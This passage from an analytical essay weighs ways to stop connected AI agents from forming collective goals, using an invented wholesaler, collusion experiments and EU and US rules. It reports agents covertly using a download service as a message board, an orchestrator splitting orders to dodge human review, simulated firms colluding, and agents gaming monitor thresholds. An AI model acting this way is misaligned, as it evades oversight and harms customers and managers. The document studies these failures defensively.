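A single firm can adopt simpler versions of these ideas. The most direct is to limit the channels and memory that components share, which stops the result of one job from shaping the next. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, giving each agent a private store ended all successful coordination. But components also forget useful things, so Orrin's purchasing agent might repeat last month's mistake with a supplier. Agents may also find another channel, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they used a service for downloading software as a message board.

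A firm can also separate the authority to plan, approve and execute, so that no component can act on its own proposals unchecked, although each handover adds delay. Orrin separates these powers, but its orders still shrank because the reviewer checked them one at a time. Separation would work better if the reviewer could see a week's orders from one supplier together.

Permissions can expire unless a person renews them, so that a component doesn't keep a power just because nobody removed it. If Orrin had 20 permissions that each lasted 90 days, its staff would face about 81 renewals a year. That is manageable, but a busy manager might approve them all without looking, as Orrin's purchasing manager nearly did with orders. Expiry is also useless if a component can extend its own permissions.

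Using models from different developers makes it less likely that the purchasing agent and the reviewer have the same bias. But the firm has to deal with more suppliers and may have to accept a weaker model for some jobs. The evidence for this measure is discouraging. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that simulated companies colluded about as much when they ran on different models (an average score of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4) as when they ran on the same one (3.0). Using different models also does little to counter a goal that comes from how the components are arranged rather than from the models themselves.

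Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. This removes the anonymity that lets harm go unattributed, but it requires a registry that everyone trusts. Knowing who took each step also doesn't explain why several harmless steps together caused harm. Identities could even strengthen unwanted cooperation, since OpenAI's agents began signing messages so they could rely on one another.

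Finally, a firm can reduce its dependence on a component by rehearsing its removal. Rehearsals interrupt work, and staff have to keep skills they seldom use. A rehearsal on one quiet afternoon may also give the firm false confidence that it could manage without the component for a month.

### Limited memory and rehearsed removal at Orrin

Suppose Orrin splits its shared memory in two. Every component can read facts about suppliers, but only the reviewer and the staff can read which orders reached a person and why. The purchasing agent can still read which supplier delivers late, but it can no longer read the record from which it learned to keep orders small.

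The orchestrator is harder to deal with because it needs a record of failed orders to prevent shortages. In the Monday cycle described earlier, it started splitting orders after only three refusals, so clearing its memory every month would slow the habit but not prevent it. Orrin would probably gain more by excluding human review time when the orchestrator records which plans finished on time, because this would remove a reason to avoid review.

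Rehearsing removal helps if the habit appears anyway. In the invented figures used earlier, removing the memory cost 11 units with twenty dependants, so the managers would accept 5 units of harm instead. Suppose rehearsals cost 0.5 units a year and give every dependant a tested fallback, which cuts the extra cost per dependant from 0.5 units to 0.1. With the fixed cost of 1 unit, removal would then cost 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units, which is less than the harm, so the managers would go ahead.

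The rehearsals would save only 5 − 3 = 2 units, so they are worthwhile only if the chance of needing them is above 0.5 / 2 = 25% a year. If the harm were 20 units, Orrin would remove the memory with or without rehearsals, and they would save 11 − 3 = 8 units, so a chance of about 6% a year would be enough. A firm that counts only its own losses might reasonably skip the rehearsals, even when the harm to its customers and suppliers would justify them.

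### Rules backed by penalties

Some researchers would rather change agents' incentives than restrict their connections. In *Institutional AI*, the theoretical companion to the collusion study, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training each model well isn't enough, because well-behaved agents can still drift into harmful cooperation. They propose a *governance graph*, a public diagram of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, fined or suspended, and the events that change its status. An automated monitor looks for violations and a controller applies the penalties. Neither needs information about the models' inner workings.

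The reasoning comes from game theory. If an agent gets *u*(*a*) from an action *a*, the institution subtracts a penalty *S*(*a*), leaving *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). Obeying is then the better choice whenever the penalty exceeds the most the agent could gain by breaking the rule. For example, a penalty of 4 points should deter a violation that gains an agent 3.

This assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches one in four, the penalty has to exceed 12 points. The proof also applies only when one agent breaks a rule while the others obey, so it leaves out the more important case for a system like Orrin's, in which several agents break the rule together.

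Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. They couldn't communicate but could see past prices, quantities and profits. The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen (2024), in which firms could earn more by colluding. There, the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the product that costs it less, each earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63.

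The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. One had no restrictions, and another banned collusion in each firm's prompt. Under the third, a governance graph, firms faced fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and received notices of their standing every round. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

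| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models, but the agents didn't simply start to obey. The controller issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

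This is good evidence that enforcement changed the firms' behaviour, but it is less clear that enforcement restored competition. The score measures specialisation and dominance, which the monitor also penalised. Two firms that shared both products equally while holding back output would have scored as competitive, although another of the monitor's signals might have caught them. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of reminding the firms of their standing every round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real business.

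Such rules would be harder to write for a single company. Competing firms aren't supposed to divide a market, so a monitor can look for signs that they have. But Orrin's components are supposed to cooperate, so someone would have to say in advance which kinds of cooperation are unwanted.

Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) relies more on dividing authority. Ruan objects to systems in which the same agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. He proposes that one branch set the rules for a task and another do the work in an isolated computing environment. An independent branch would check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Software contracts would enforce this division on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter.

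This could stop Orrin's orchestrator from rewriting the rules it works under, but the checking branch could still approve a hundred small orders one by one unless a rule required it to look at the total. Ruan illustrates the scheme with a design-level case study of payments between countries, which can't show whether real agents would find a way around it. Ruan also works for the foundation behind the proposed system, which has its own digital token, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

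Pierucci and colleagues' approach is easier to add to existing products because it needs only a record of what agents do. Ruan's approach requires rebuilding the system around the division of authority, but it would give firmer protection against a component that ignores penalties. Nobody appears to have compared the two, or tested whether either would prevent a system-level goal from forming. It is also unknown whether the fines would still work with more than two firms, or with firms that can talk to one another.

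### Levers from biology

The theory of major transitions suggests a different kind of measure, which is to keep whole systems from being units of selection. Each year, the software vendor imagined earlier replaced the less profitable half of its sixty connected systems with copies of the more profitable half. It could instead copy the parts separately.

Suppose the habit of avoiding human review requires both a certain set of notes and a certain orchestrator setting. Of the 60 firms, 30 have the notes, 30 have the setting, and 15 have both. Those 15 earn the most. If the vendor copies whole systems, 30 firms have the habit after one year and all 60 have it after two. If the vendor instead takes notes and settings separately from the surviving firms and pairs them at random, about 27 firms still have the habit after one year and 52 after two. Breaking up successful combinations hardly helps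 here, because selection makes both parts common.

Starting each copy with an empty memory would work better, because the habit would then have to develop again at every firm. However, the firms would lose any useful lessons in the notes.

It may also help to keep components able to work in other systems, since in biology the ability to move between hosts seems to help keep partners separate. For Orrin, this means buying components that follow common standards and that another vendor could replace. But the same standards make components easy to connect, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to speed up the growth of the patchwork.

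Conflict between members also keeps groups from becoming individuals, and a firm could create it by rewarding its reviewer for finding faults. The comparison is weak here, because a reviewer's opposition lasts only as long as its training and instructions support it. If the firm then selects components for how smoothly they work together, it would tend to remove the conflict.

The larger weakness is that few organisations copy whole systems, and restricting copying between firms wouldn't affect the selection of plans inside Orrin.

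### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Its definition of an AI system is broad and doesn't limit a system to one model or one vendor. If Orrin operated in the EU, its connected components could count as one system.

That wouldn't bring much regulation, because the strictest duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, depend on a system's intended purpose. They apply to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to some safety-related products. They wouldn't apply to Orrin's purchasing system, because buying plumbing parts isn't a listed use. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for the listed uses to as late as December 2027.

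The Act does cover some changes made to AI systems after sale. A company takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use or substantially modifies one that is already high-risk. Gradual integration may meet neither condition, because a company can connect one ordinary business tool after another without giving any of them a high-risk purpose.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act ties these risks to the models' capabilities, although its introductory text also mentions the effects of interaction and tool use. A developer could therefore test how its model behaves in a group, but it would still not know about the notes and the reviewer that shape the model's behaviour at Orrin.

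In the United States, the main commitments at the end of 2026 are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) lists the dates the White House later published. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

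These commitments could help with an incident like July's, which involved a developer's own agents, if the auditors examine groups of agents as well as single models. They don't bind a wholesaler that connects products from five vendors. So neither the EU's rules nor the US commitments regulate a system simply because it combines several components, though the EU's rules can cover such a system if they list its use.

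Ordinary law still makes Orrin responsible for its contracts, whichever component placed the order. Tomašev and colleagues see corporate law as a model for groups of agents, because courts can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. They also suggest that insurers could charge more for riskier arrangements, or refuse to cover them. Liability gives Orrin a reason to avoid harm that someone can prove in court, but much less reason to worry about a slow loss of control that leaves suppliers paid and customers served.

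### What prevention gives up

All these measures give up some of the benefits of integration. Memory improves an orchestrator's results, automatic approval saves time, and a component with few permissions can't deal with surprises. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safer agents will cost more and run more slowly, so that buyers choose less careful competitors. They hope that safety certificates will let careful sellers charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. As in the dispute between Critch and his critics, much depends on the size of the extra cost.

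The best reply is that only some uses need strict limits. Orrin's forecaster is a modest risk because it returns a table of numbers and can't place an order. A chain of frozen models that starts every job with an empty memory is also a modest risk, and comes closest to the conditions under which Proposition 16 rules out a collective agent. The case for limits is much stronger where a system remembers its results, acts on the outside world and has many other components relying on it. At Orrin this describes the orchestrator, the purchasing agent and the memory they share, so the firm could leave the forecaster unrestricted and keep most of the savings.

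Integration changes which tools need limits, so this reply is persuasive only about a system at any one moment. The tool for chasing late invoices looked harmless when Orrin bought it, but it became important because it was the ninth component to rely on the shared memory. A firm that assesses only new products would miss this, as would a law based only on each product's intended purpose.

Orrin could instead run its check whenever one component starts to rely on another. With the earlier figures, removing the memory costs 5 units once eight components depend on it, which equals the harm the managers later discovered. The firm would then have to pay for fallbacks before connecting a ninth component. This rule costs little while the system is small, but the managers must estimate the harm before they have seen any.
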